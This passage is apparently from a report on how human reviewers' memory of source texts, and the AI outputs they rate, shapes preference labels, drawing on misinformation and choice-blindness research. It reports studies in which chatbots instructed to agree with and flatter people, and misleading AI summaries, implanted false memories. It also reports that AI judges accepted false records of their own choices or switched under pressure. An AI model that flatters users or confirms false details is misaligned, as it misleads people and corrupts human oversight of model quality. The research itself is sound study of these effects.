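Unusual details are sometimes easier to remember than ordinary ones. Greene and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people remembered things that fitted a schema and things that violated it better than things unrelated to it. One explanation, from *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities* by Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979), is that people store an ordinary event as a pointer to the general script, which covers the typical actions, plus a separate tag for each atypical action.

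Bower and colleagues tested this by adding incidents to their stories. Some were obstacles the character had to deal with, such as a menu in a language the character could not read. Others were distractions that interrupted the routine, such as a waiter spilling soup on the customer, or minor errors, such as a waitress bringing a hot dog instead of a hamburger. After ten minutes on another task, students recalled 60% of the obstacles, 56% of the distractions and 42% of the errors, compared with 38% of the routine actions. The difference between errors and routine actions was not statistically reliable. Students recalled only 32% of irrelevant details, such as the typeface on the menu.

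The cleaner in the fire report is more like the hot dog than the soup. A cleaner is a little less expected than a guard, but not strange enough to make a reader stop and think. The schema therefore doesn't help the reader remember the cleaner, and surprise helps only a little.

People can also remember that something odd was there but remember it incorrectly. In *Out of place out of mind*, people studied room scenes with some objects in unexpected places, such as a pan on a stool in a kitchen. They recalled these objects more often than those in their usual places, but when they put objects back in the scene from memory, they were more likely to move the misplaced ones to where they would normally be. Knowing a character's concerns can have a similar effect on memory for stories. Owens, Bower and Black (1979), in *The "soap opera" effect in story recall*, found that readers who knew what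 a character was worrying about, such as an unwanted pregnancy, distorted many of the character's dull actions in recall and recognition.

The way a summary departs from the source also affects whether people notice. Maki (1989), in *Recognition of added and deleted details in scripts*, gave people actions from routines and later tested whether they noticed changes. They noticed added details better than missing ones. They also noticed unexpected additions more often than expected ones, but whether a detail was expected made no difference to how well they noticed its deletion.

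These findings suggest which errors a reviewer would catch from memory. The examples below are predictions, since none of the experiments used model-written summaries:

| In the report | In the summary | Would a reviewer object? |
|---|---|---|
| A cleaner raised the alarm | A guard raised the alarm | Often not, because the guard is expected and the cleaner is only mildly surprising |
| No mention of sirens | Fire engines arrived with sirens on | Often not, because this is an expected addition |
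| A parrot's screaming raised the alarm | A guard raised the alarm | Probably, because the parrot is memorable |
| A cleaner raised the alarm | A parrot's screaming raised the alarm | Probably, even with little memory of the report |
| The cleaner's bucket was green | The cleaner's bucket was blue | Rarely, because the colour is neither expected nor striking |

Reviewers should therefore be good at catching a model's bizarre mistakes, and at noticing when it makes a bizarre source sound normal. They should miss errors mostly when the summary makes a slightly unusual source sound ordinary. A reviewer might also remember the parrot but still accept a summary that puts it in its cage, when in the report it was sitting on a forklift truck.

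### How reliable is memory in general?

Brewin, Andrews and Mickes (2020) argue in *Regaining Consensus on the Reliability of Memory* that memory is malleable but essentially reliable, and that researchers have neglected this older consensus for about 20 years. They dispute the evidence for three popular claims: that people's confidence in a memory is only weakly related to its accuracy, that memories of invented childhood events are easy to implant, and that the public wrongly thinks memory works like a video camera.

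Even if Brewin and colleagues are right about all of these, the second and third have little to do with whether a reviewer can remember what a document stated. The first is more relevant because, if confidence tracks accuracy, reviewers who feel unsure have a good reason to reopen the source. But the office experiments suggest that confidence can track accuracy across many ordinary memories and still be a poor guide to details that fit a schema unusually well.

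The strongest evidence that memory is reliable comes from *The Truth Is Out There* (Diamond, Armson and Levine, 2020). Younger and older adults had complex real-world experiences that the researchers could verify, then freely recalled them days to years later. They remembered less as time passed, but 93% to 95% of the details they gave were accurate, regardless of age or delay. Memory scientists and other academics surveyed had expected much lower accuracy.

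Researchers also disagree about what Bartlett believed. According to Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, he gave examples of impressively detailed and accurate recall and used schema theory to explain those as well, but modern authors often credit him with the view that all remembering is more or less a distortion. Ost and Costall add that Bartlett did make some unqualified claims about memory's unreliability, which neither his experiments nor his theory support. Johnston (2001), in *The Repeated Reproduction of Bartlett's Remembering*, suggests that psychologists have reshaped Bartlett's theory to suit their interests, much as he thought people reshape what they remember.

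This correction does not affect Bergman and Roediger's finding that distortion increased with delay, because that finding does not depend on all remembering being distorted. But it does change how we should think of schemas, since the same knowledge that produces errors also produces a good deal of accurate recall.

Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) make a related criticism of the laboratory evidence. Experiments on false memory typically remove the item that people most expect, such as the books from the office or "needle" from the list, which can make prior knowledge look mostly harmful. Real offices usually contain books, so someone who fills a gap in memory with books will normally be right.

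One reply is that a model's plausible mistake puts the reviewer in much the same position as the missing books put the people in the experiment. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 claims, of which 95 are faithful and five are false but sound normal. If the faithful claims all sound normal too, a reviewer who accepts whatever sounds normal will judge 95% of the claims correctly and catch none of the errors. Memory's average reliability is therefore a poor guide to how many errors reviewers will catch, which depends heavily on how often the model's errors sound normal.

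### Choosing what to report

The two sides may also be testing memory with different tasks. People who recall an event freely can leave out whatever they are unsure of, but a reviewer has to accept or reject statements that somebody else chose, including ones the reviewer would not have mentioned. If this explains the disagreement, free recall should be accurate and judgements of plausible statements much less accurate.

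There is good evidence that letting people skip questions, instead of making them answer every one, substantially raises the share of their answers that are correct. People judge how likely each answer is to be right and withhold the doubtful ones. The share rises further with a stronger incentive to be accurate, and in one experiment with such an incentive, a quarter of the participants made no errors. The 89% accuracy in the word-list experiments also comes from free recall, where people can leave out words they are unsure of.

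Other results do not fit. Bower and colleagues' students also recalled freely and were told to be accurate, yet 19% to 31% of the actions they wrote down were unstated parts of the routine. People freely recalling "The War of the Ghosts" also distorted it a great deal. Greene and colleagues' participants could answer that they did not remember the events, yet some claimed to remember events that had never taken place. By contrast, Xu and Huan's younger participants had to choose an object once they had recognised the cue, and more than nine in ten of their choices were right.

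Withholding an answer helps only when the wrong answer feels doubtful. A student who is sure that John arrived at the doctor's office has no reason to leave it out. The experiments also differ in how often expectations were right. Bower and colleagues deliberately left typical actions out of their stories and counted them as unstated when students supplied them. In a real event, most typical things do happen, so some of the accurate details in Diamond and colleagues' study could have been good guesses. A rich personal experience is also easier to distinguish from other experiences than 18 short stories read in ten minutes are from one another.

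The freedom to leave things out therefore explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it. A direct test would have people read the same document and then either retell it or judge a summary of it, with the same details at stake in both tasks. None of these experiments did that. For now, the safest prediction is that letting reviewers answer "I don't remember" would help with claims they find doubtful, but much less with the guard, whom they may feel sure they read about.

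## How reading a model's answer can change memory of the source

A reader may remember a security guard who wasn't in the source because they expected one, or because a summary mentioned one. Reviewers usually read the source before the output, so when they rate Summary B, the last thing they have read about the alarm is that a guard raised it. Psychologists call a false detail encountered after an event *post-event misinformation*, and they call the resulting loss of memory accuracy the *misinformation effect*.

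With the fire report, it could happen like this:

1. The reviewer reads the report and may or may not take in the cleaner.
2. Some time later, they read in the summary that a guard raised the alarm.
3. If they remember the cleaner and notice the conflict, they can mark the error. People's recollections are more likely to change when they do not notice a conflict straight away.
4. If they notice nothing, they now have a memory of a guard raising the alarm, and it is fresher than anything they remember from the report.
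5. When they come to give a rating, the guard feels familiar, and they have to work out whether they read about the guard in the report or only in the summary.

The last step is *source monitoring*, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay described in 1993. A "source" here is anything a memory came from, including the summary. Smołka and Rubínová (2026) explain in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* that people infer a memory's origin when they remember it, because the memory carries no fixed label. One clue is how vivid the detail seems. In most experiments the event is a film or a set of slides and the misinformation is text, so participants have reason to doubt a detail they remember without an image. A reviewer may have fewer clues, because they read two texts about the same fire, perhaps on the same screen.

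People can be wrong about where a text came from even when they helped write it. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether 184 people remembered working on particular texts and, separately, whether they remembered writing them alone or with AI. It reports that users misremember which texts they wrote with AI.

When a reviewer first reads about the guard, their memory of the report is still intact, so they have a chance to catch the error. The misinformation can do further damage only if they miss the error then and judge the point later, for example after finishing a long output or when a second summary of the same report also mentions a guard.

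### Stop signs and yield signs

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*. They showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red car turns a corner and knocks down a pedestrian. In one slide, the car waits at a stop sign or, for about half the students, a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which mentioned either the right sign or the wrong one in passing. Twenty minutes later, they saw both versions of the slide and tried to pick the one they had seen. Of the students whose question named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question named the wrong sign, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

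A further experiment with 648 students varied when the misleading question was asked. Averaged over delays of 20 minutes to a week between the slides and the test, 46% chose correctly if the question came straight after the slides, but only 31.5% did if it came just before the test. Reviewers are closer to the second group, because they read the output shortly before they rate it. Students in the second group were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, although across the whole experiment more confident answers were more likely to be correct.

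In the experiment most like a review, eighty people saw slides of a different accident and then read a three-paragraph account of it, supposedly written by someone who had had much more time to look at the slides. People later recognised the right version of a detail 70.8% of the time when the account left it out, but 55.3% of the time when the account got it wrong, for instance by putting a shovel instead of a pair of skis against a tree.

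These results have held up. FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2025 study by Wiechert and colleagues as a successful replication of the traffic-sign experiment. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pooled 480 studies with 59,079 participants and found a substantial average effect of 0.735 standard deviations. The effect size varied so much between studies that the review suggests treating the misinformation effect as a family of related effects.

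### Did the memory change, or only the answer?

A student who picks the wrong sign may still remember the right one, but go along with what they think the experimenters want or trust the questionnaire over their own memory. To check this, Loftus and colleagues had another 90 students choose a sign, then told them about the trick and asked which sign they had seen and which their questionnaire had named. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen wrongly, only 12% said that they had seen one sign and read about the other.

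McCloskey and Zaragoza raised a harder objection in 1985. They argued that a misleading text can lower scores without changing anyone's memory of what they saw. In their experiments, people saw slides of a maintenance man repairing a chair with, say, a hammer, then read a text that called the tool a screwdriver. Suppose that 40 people in 100 remember the hammer. Without the misleading text, the other 60 guess between hammer and screwdriver and 30 guess right, so 70 are right in all. If all 100 read about a screwdriver, the 40 who remember the hammer still choose it. But if half of the other 60 pick the screwdriver because they read about it, and the remaining 30 guess, only 15 of the 60 are right and the total drops to 55.

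McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test so that people chose between the hammer and a wrench, which the text had not mentioned. Reading about a screwdriver gives people no reason to choose the wrench, so scores should drop only if the text has damaged or blocked the memory of the hammer. In six experiments, they found no reliable drop.

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, called this account plausible but questioned whether the new test was enough to settle the matter. People who have forgotten the hammer will still guess it half the time, so the test shows only half of any memory loss. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, pooled 44 results from tests of this kind. Only 14 were statistically reliable on their own, but the pooled results showed a small drop in accuracy, from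 75.8% to 71.7%. If everyone who doesn't remember guesses, the share who remembered the original detail fell from about 52% to 43%. Misled people can also be slower on this test even when they are as accurate as everyone else, which suggests some interference that accuracy scores don't measure.

Misinformation makes some original memories harder to recall, but much of the misinformation effect comes from people who had already forgotten the detail, or never took it in, and accepted the one they were given. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* concludes that both memory and people's strategies for answering play a part.

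For a preference label, it makes little difference which of these happened. A reviewer who never noticed the cleaner, one who forgot the cleaner, and one who half remembers the cleaner but trusts the summary will all accept the summary's mention of a guard, so the developer receives the same label from each.

The remedy depends largely on whether the reviewer still has some memory of the cleaner. Asking reviewers to think back carefully to the report takes almost no effort and could help one who half remembers the cleaner, but it can't help one who has no memory of the cleaner at all. Rereading the passage works for all of them, because the cleaner is still named in the report. But reviewers who feel sure about the guard have no reason to reread, so a developer who leaves the decision to them will miss many of the cases where rereading would help most.

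### False details from chatbots and summaries

In some recent experiments, the misleading material came from an AI system. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera film of an armed robbery. Some took a memory test straight away. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained something false. One, for example, mentioned the robbers' car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. People answered in a written survey, to a scripted chatbot, or to a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with people. If someone accepted that there had been a car, the chatbot's reply confirmed the answer, elaborated on the car and praised the person's attention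 to detail.

The table gives the average share of the five false details that people accepted in the memory test:

| What came between the film and the test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the survey, so talking to a machine made little difference in itself. Both chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference between them came from the agreeable one confirming people's answers. People who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as those who had gone straight to the test, while confidence in true memories was about the same in every group. After a week, the false-memory gap between these two groups had narrowed from about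 26 points to 16, mainly because the people who had gone straight to the test were making more mistakes.

These figures do not measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead people, because the researchers wrote the misleading questions and told the chatbot to flatter. They are most relevant to a reviewer who asks a model about a document while rating that model's work. If the reviewer suggests that the guard raised the alarm and the model agrees, its agreement may feel like a second piece of evidence.

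In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) came closer to the reviewer's situation by having each of their 180 participants first read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, two groups read an AI summary of the article, one honest and one misleading. Two other groups discussed the article with a chatbot, again one honest and one misleading, and a fifth group did neither. Each group had 36 people. Participants then answered yes, no or unsure to whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article.

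People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and recognised the fewest true points. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the honest conditions, but the difference could have been due to chance. This comparison matters most for reviewers, because they read summaries far more often than they discuss them. The direct evidence that a false AI summary changes people's memory of an article is therefore weak, although the study may have missed a moderate effect with groups of 36, and the written account of the car accident did mislead people.

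Another difference in this experiment was that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot became less sure of the things they remembered correctly. Such doubt could be useful if it leads reviewers to recheck the article, but it could also lead them to give up a correct objection.

Images can mislead in the same way. In an experiment from the MIT Media Lab, people looked at photographs and later saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited versions of them. They reported 2.05 times as many false memories as people who saw the unedited photographs again, and were 1.19 times as confident in them.

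A chatbot can also help memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), a chatbot asked mock witnesses brief questions soon after an event, and these witnesses remembered more in a later interview. A developer could similarly ask reviewers what they remember of a document before showing them the output. This carries some risk because in several experiments an early test made people more open to later misinformation, though *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* found no reliable effect of such tests overall.

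### When several people read the same false account

If several reviewers rate Summary B, they all read about the same guard. *Shared memories of event details in the human brain are altered* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false account leads different people to the same false memory.

Forty-three students lay in a brain scanner and watched eight events, such as a theft and a robbery, each told in 50 pictures. Twelve pictures in each event contained a detail that the researchers later misreported. One showed a man hiding behind a lamp post. The students described each event aloud from memory. Three hours later, they read an account, supposedly by another witness, that put the man behind a tree trunk. Ten minutes after that, they described the original pictures again.

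In the second description, students gave the account's false version of 6.78% of the details, excluding those they had already got wrong in the same way before reading the account. They gave the true version of 16.59% in both descriptions. For most details they gave neither version, because they left out the scene or described it without the detail.

The researchers then counted how often two students made the same false addition. Among pairs who had seen the same version of a picture, this happened 313 times. If the errors had been spread at random across students and pictures, it would have happened about 200 times. Students evidently picked up some false details more easily than others. The brain scans are consistent with this. Students who later shared a false memory had similar activity in one region at the front of the brain while they read the false account, but the researchers found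 no such similarity for the details of the original pictures.

This is relevant to the premise that reviewers misremember in the same direction. Reviewers who have forgotten who raised the alarm might each imagine someone different, although shared expectations make a guard more likely. Reviewers who have read Summary B, however, have all seen the same wrong answer.

True memories outnumbered false ones by more than two to one in this experiment, even after the misleading account, so most reviewers would not necessarily accept the sentence about the guard. But the experiment tested free recall, whereas a reviewer has to pass or fail the sentence. In the traffic-sign experiments, where people also had to choose, most of those who had been misled chose wrongly.

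### Warnings, and people who are looking for errors

None of these participants was asked to find mistakes. Loftus's students thought they were answering questions about an accident, Shao's thought they were reading another witness's account, and Chan's thought they were helping a police chatbot. A reviewer knows that the output may be wrong and may be reading it for that reason. This should make conflicts with the source easier to notice, but there appears to be no experiment in which people are given a source, lose access to it, look for errors in a model's summary, and are then tested on their memory of the source.

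The closest available evidence comes from research on warnings. Greene, Flynn and Loftus (1982) told some people that the police cadet who wrote the misleading report was inexperienced. This warning reduced the misinformation effect, but did not remove it, when people heard it before reading the report. It made no difference when they heard it afterwards. Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024), in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, found that an early warning changes how people take in the false information. Reviewers know before they read an answer that it may be wrong, because their job is to check it, so they should be less suggestible than the witnesses in these experiments.

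Later warnings also work better than the 1982 result suggested. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 papers in which the warning came just before the memory test. It measured the effect of misinformation as an *odds ratio*, the odds of a right answer without misinformation divided by the odds with it, so 1 means no effect. The odds ratio for remembering the original detail was 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one. If people who have not been misled get 80% right, those figures correspond to 54% for misled people without a warning and 73% with one. A warning can't restore a detail that is gone, so many of the misled people must still have had the original memory.

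The most effective warnings explained the purpose of the experiment and why the two accounts differed, so that people knew they might remember two conflicting versions. Only three of the papers included such warnings. Making a warning more specific in other ways had no consistent effect. This suggests that telling reviewers a detail can feel familiar because they have just read it in the output is more useful than a general reminder that models make mistakes.

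Warnings may help reviewers less when they read many similar documents. Smołka and Rubínová showed 309 people four videos of surveillance missions that followed the same pattern but differed in their details, then gave them a false account of the first mission. A general warning reduced errors when people had to recognise the right detail, but not when they had to recall it. People also found it harder to reject a false detail if it came from another mission than if it was entirely new. Similarly, if a model's answer wrongly mentions a guard, a reviewer who remembers one from an earlier fire report could find the error especially hard to reject.

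A warning can also make people reject things that are true. Echterhoff and colleagues found that warned participants rejected some correct details because the discredited account had mentioned them, which they called the *tainted truth effect*. Blank and Launay found almost no such effect on average. But a reviewer who has forgotten who raised the alarm and has learned to distrust summaries might doubt Summary A's correct claim that it was the cleaner as much as Summary B's false claim that it was the guard.

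## Ratings given from memory and reviewers' memory of their own choices

The damage a poor memory of the source does to a rating depends partly on when the reviewer decides. A reviewer who spots the guard while reading Summary B can mark the summary down at once, and the mark will stand even if they later forget the reason. If they read everything before deciding, they can use only what they still remember. Reviewers may also need to remember their own decisions, for example when a developer asks them to explain or revise a rating.

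### Judging while reading and judging afterwards

Hastie and Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, drew the basic distinction between on-line and memory-based judgements. In an *on-line judgement* (the term is unrelated to the internet), people form an opinion as the information comes in and keep updating it. In a *memory-based judgement*, they have no opinion yet when asked for one, so they recall what they can and judge from that.

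Beauvois and Cambon (1997) describe how an on-line judgement can outlast the evidence for it:

1. A piece of information leads to a first judgement, which the person may not put into words.
2. The person remembers the judgement but may let the information go.
3. The next piece of information changes the judgement.
4. By the end, the person has an opinion but may no longer have the material behind it.

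A reviewer who is asked how one fact affected their rating would have to recall the whole chain of earlier judgements. It is easier to fall back on a theory about what usually matters, so a reviewer can give a sound rating and still explain it poorly.

When people judge from memory, what they remember should predict what they decide, so a reviewer who recalls three faults in an answer should rate it lower than one who recalls only one. Hastie and Park found that when people judge on-line, forming their opinion as they take in the information, memory and judgement are usually only weakly related. So if reviewers remember almost nothing of a document a day later, that doesn't show that their ratings of its summaries were bad.

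Most of the evidence that memory and judgement are independent came from asking people to recall the information they had received. *Does Memory Affect Judgment?* (Moser, 1992) reports two experiments that also used a measure based on what people generated themselves, which should be closer to what they had in mind when they judged. That measure showed a link between memory and judgement where the usual recall test showed none. Some judgements that seemed to be made on-line, as the information arrived, may therefore have depended on memory.

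Reviewers usually check faithfulness partly on the spot and partly from memory. While reading the fire report, a reviewer doesn't know which details the summaries will get wrong, so they can't judge those errors yet. They can judge the sentence about the guard as soon as they reach it in Summary B, but unless they look up the passage in the report, they are comparing the sentence with their memory of it. Deciding promptly keeps a reviewer from forgetting the summary, but doesn't help with what they have already forgotten of the report.

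The reviewer's task is harder if the question comes late. If they compare the two summaries for clarity, close both, and then find a second question about which was more faithful, they must remember both the report and the summaries. There is also some evidence that judging from memory favours whatever is easy to believe. In three experiments, believable evidence influenced people's conclusions more when they had to recall it than when they had it in front of them.

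### Delayed ratings of people at work

Managers often rate employees weeks or months after watching them work, and psychologists have studied how the delay affects the ratings. One common worry is *halo*, the tendency of a rater's scores on different qualities to rise and fall together. For example, a manager who likes an employee might rate them highly on everything. If raters forget details but keep a general impression, halo should increase and accuracy should fall.

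Murphy and Balzer (1986), in *Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations*, tested this with two groups of 46 and 36 students. The students watched four videotaped lectures. They rated half of the lecturers straight afterwards and the rest from memory the next day.

The delayed ratings showed more halo, but they were also more accurate. They were closer to experts' scores for the same tapes, both on how the lecturers differed on each quality and on which qualities were generally stronger. Murphy and Balzer suggest that the students relied on a general impression the next day, and that this impression kept more of the useful information than the many details they had in mind immediately after a lecture.

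A general impression was probably an unusually good guide to these tapes. In the set they came from, the experts' scores for different qualities were correlated at about 0.95, so a lecturer rated highly on one quality was rated highly on nearly all of them. This may also be roughly true of some model outputs, since a confused answer is often incomplete and badly organised too. But the two fire summaries are equally clear and complete, and a general impression of either does not include who raised the alarm. The experiment therefore gives reason to expect that delay does little harm to ratings of overall quality, and perhaps some good, but much less reason to expect the same of ratings that depend on a single false detail.

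Ratings do not get steadily worse with longer delays. When students rated lectures from the same set immediately or after one, two or seven days, only two of eleven measures of error and accuracy changed reliably. One was how well the students ranked the lecturers overall, which got worse at delays of more than a day. Their ratings did not drift further towards their beliefs about which qualities go together with longer delays.

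The accuracy of ratings given from memory can also depend on why people were watching. In *Effect of purpose of observation on accuracy of immediate and delayed performance ratings* (1989), 182 people watched lectures either to appraise the lecturer or to learn the content, and gave their ratings immediately or after one, three or seven days. At the long delays, those who had watched to learn gave more accurate ratings. One possible explanation is that people who watch to rate form an opinion as they watch and don't retain the details, while people who watch to learn remember more of them. If reviewers do the same, reading a report only to rate its summaries might leave them with a worse memory of it than reading it for information.

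When people rate something after a delay, what they saw in the meantime can also affect the rating. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (1986), 183 people watched an average lecture, followed by either two good lectures or two poor ones. When they rated the average lecture after a delay, those who had then seen good lectures rated it higher than those who had seen poor ones. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a long conversation and rates it at the end may remember a mediocre third answer as better than it was because the model did well afterwards.

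Keeping notes is one remedy, and research on diary-keeping gives it limited support. *The Effect of Diary-Keeping on Performance Appraisal Rating Levels* (Cisneros, 1996) compared people who kept a diary of a teacher's performance, people who filled in a rating scale every week, and people who did neither. The diary-keepers gave the highest final ratings and those who did neither gave the lowest, with reliable differences on six of nine scales. Cisneros suspects that the diaries made the ratings more accurate, but they may have only made the raters more generous. These explanations are hard to separate without an independent measure of how well the teachers taught.

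Notes also have a weakness when reviewers use them to check a summary's faithfulness. A reviewer taking notes on the fire report has no reason to write down "cleaner" unless they expect the summary to get that detail wrong.

### When somebody swaps the choice

People can also lose track of which option they chose. *Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that somebody has swapped one's recorded choice for another. In the original experiments by Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, then received the other photograph and explained why they had picked it. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In experiments on moral and political opinions, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

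Wu (2026) applied the method to AI feedback in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset of preference labels. Each answer was at most 500 characters long. People saw the conversation with both answers side by side and picked the better one. After ten of the 20 choices, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four of those ten pages showed the answer they had rejected.

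People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Wu then sorted all 200 justifications by which answer they referred to, using language models for the first pass and a manual check afterwards:

| What the justification referred to | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% | The participant wrote that this was not the answer they had selected |
| The answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for extra detail about Columbus, which only the original answer contained |
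| The answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% | Praise for a clear list of steps, which only the swapped answer contained |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus became linked with Lucifer. The page then showed the rejected answer, according to which Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the sun and moon. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

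Cases like that were a minority, and more of the justifications fitted the answer people had chosen than the swapped one. Some participants evidently remembered their choice, or their reasons for it, and wrote from memory without taking in what was on the page. Others may have noticed the swap and not mentioned it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification mentioned it, but nine people who had never objected described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. So 91% is the share of swaps that people did not object to, and the share they failed to notice may be lower.

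The participants probably had weak preferences, and so had little reason to remember which answers they chose. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### What a swapped choice can affect

Wu argues that a reviewer who notices a swap but doesn't object leaves the same corrupted label as one who never notices. That is true if the label has already been corrupted, but in this experiment people chose with both answers in view and the swap came afterwards, so it could not have affected the quality of the first label. In ordinary preference labelling, the platform records the answer the reviewer clicks and doesn't swap it afterwards.

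The experiment is more relevant to what happens after reviewers submit their choices. Wu's result suggests that if a software fault reversed human raters' labels, the raters would miss most of the reversals when looking back over their answers one at a time. Faults of this sort do occur. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference data with ratings supplied by AI models. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

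Written explanations would not have been a reliable check on the labels either. Of the 200 justifications, 18 were complaints, 42 supported the wrong answer, and 71 could have supported any answer. The other 69 would have helped, but only if a supervisor compared them with both answers.

A false record could also influence later labels. In follow-up studies of choice blindness, people who had accepted a swapped face as their own choice tended to prefer that face when they chose again, and swapping people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. If a developer shows reviewers a wrong record of what they chose and asks them to reconsider their ratings, some may change their views to match it.

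Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both answers on screen, which should make a swap much easier to notice. Asking for a reason might have helped people notice the swap by making them look more closely, or hindered them by distracting them. The 9% figure comes from a page that showed one answer and no label, so it may not apply well to other designs.

### AI judges and their earlier answers

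Since AI models now do much of the rating, Wu ran a similar test on fifteen of them, with 200 pairs of answers each. For each pair, the model picked an answer and explained why. Wu then thanked it for preferring the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. A control message with the same wording named the answer the model had actually picked.

Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false account at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. Wu then repeated the test but had the models give only their choice in the first turn, without reasons. Four models became significantly more likely to accept the false account, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model became less likely to accept it, and six corrected the mistake almost every time in both versions.

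Wu concludes that some models detected the mismatch by comparing the message with their earlier reasoning, while others re-examined the answers. Both methods differ somewhat from human memory because the model's first choice was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 could have checked which answer it had picked, but Wu's human participants had no record of their choices on screen.

Social pressure had a much larger effect than a calm misstatement of the model's choice. Even when the message named the choice correctly, adding that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider led the median model to switch 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two.

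The models included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5, all well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. The comparison between models is more useful because it shows that a developer can't assume an AI judge will reject a wrong record of its own choice, and that a written reason next to the choice helps some judges do so. A written reason might also help people, since a reviewer who wrote "the report has a cleaner, not a guard" when choosing Summary A would have something specific to check a wrong record against.

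### Memories that favour the chosen option

People who remember their choice correctly may still misremember the options. *Choice-supportive misremembering* means remembering the options in a way that makes the chosen one look better or the rejected one look worse. Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, reviewed the research and divided it into four types. For a reviewer who has picked Summary B, they might look like this:

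- *Misattribution*: Summary A had a clumsy opening, and so did B, but the reviewer remembers a good feature of A, such as its clear timeline, as belonging to B.
- *Fact distortion*: both summaries were 200 words long, but the reviewer remembers B as shorter.
- *False memory*: the reviewer remembers B giving the cost of the damage, which neither summary mentioned.
- *Selective forgetting*: the reviewer remembers what was good about B and forgets its clumsy opening.

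The evidence is solid only for misattribution, and only when people see a feature and have to say which option it belonged to. Every misattribution study in the review found the effect. It comes more from attributing good features to the chosen option than from attributing bad features to the rejected one. There are few studies of the other types, and one in which people recalled the options freely found no such bias.

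People who had simply received one of the options, rather than chosen it, did not remember it more favourably unless they believed that somebody had assigned it in their best interest. When people misremembered which option they had picked, their memories favoured the one they *thought* they had picked. So if a reviewer accepts a record that wrongly lists Summary B as their choice, they may start to remember B as the better summary.

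Participants in these studies chose between things like houses, job candidates and blind dates, and were tested on their memory at most two days later. A preference label is also a choice between two options with several features, so the effect could well carry over to labeling. It would do the most damage when a reviewer has to defend a label to a colleague without the summaries in front of them. It can't change a label already given, and reopening both summaries should correct most of it.

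### Forgotten judgements and judgements never firmly held

A reviewer who gives different answers to the same question on different days may have forgotten something, or may never have had much of an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues focus mainly on the second possibility. They call an answer from someone with no real opinion a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so it may differ next time.

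They looked for both in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where someone had rated exactly the same answer from the same model twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to confusion or carelessness, and one to a real but unsettled view. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next.

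Forgetting the source probably doesn't explain these changes, because a greeting contains almost nothing to forget. But the researchers had to infer the causes from the content and the scores, and nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking. The researchers also picked the 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the cases don't show how often people change their minds.

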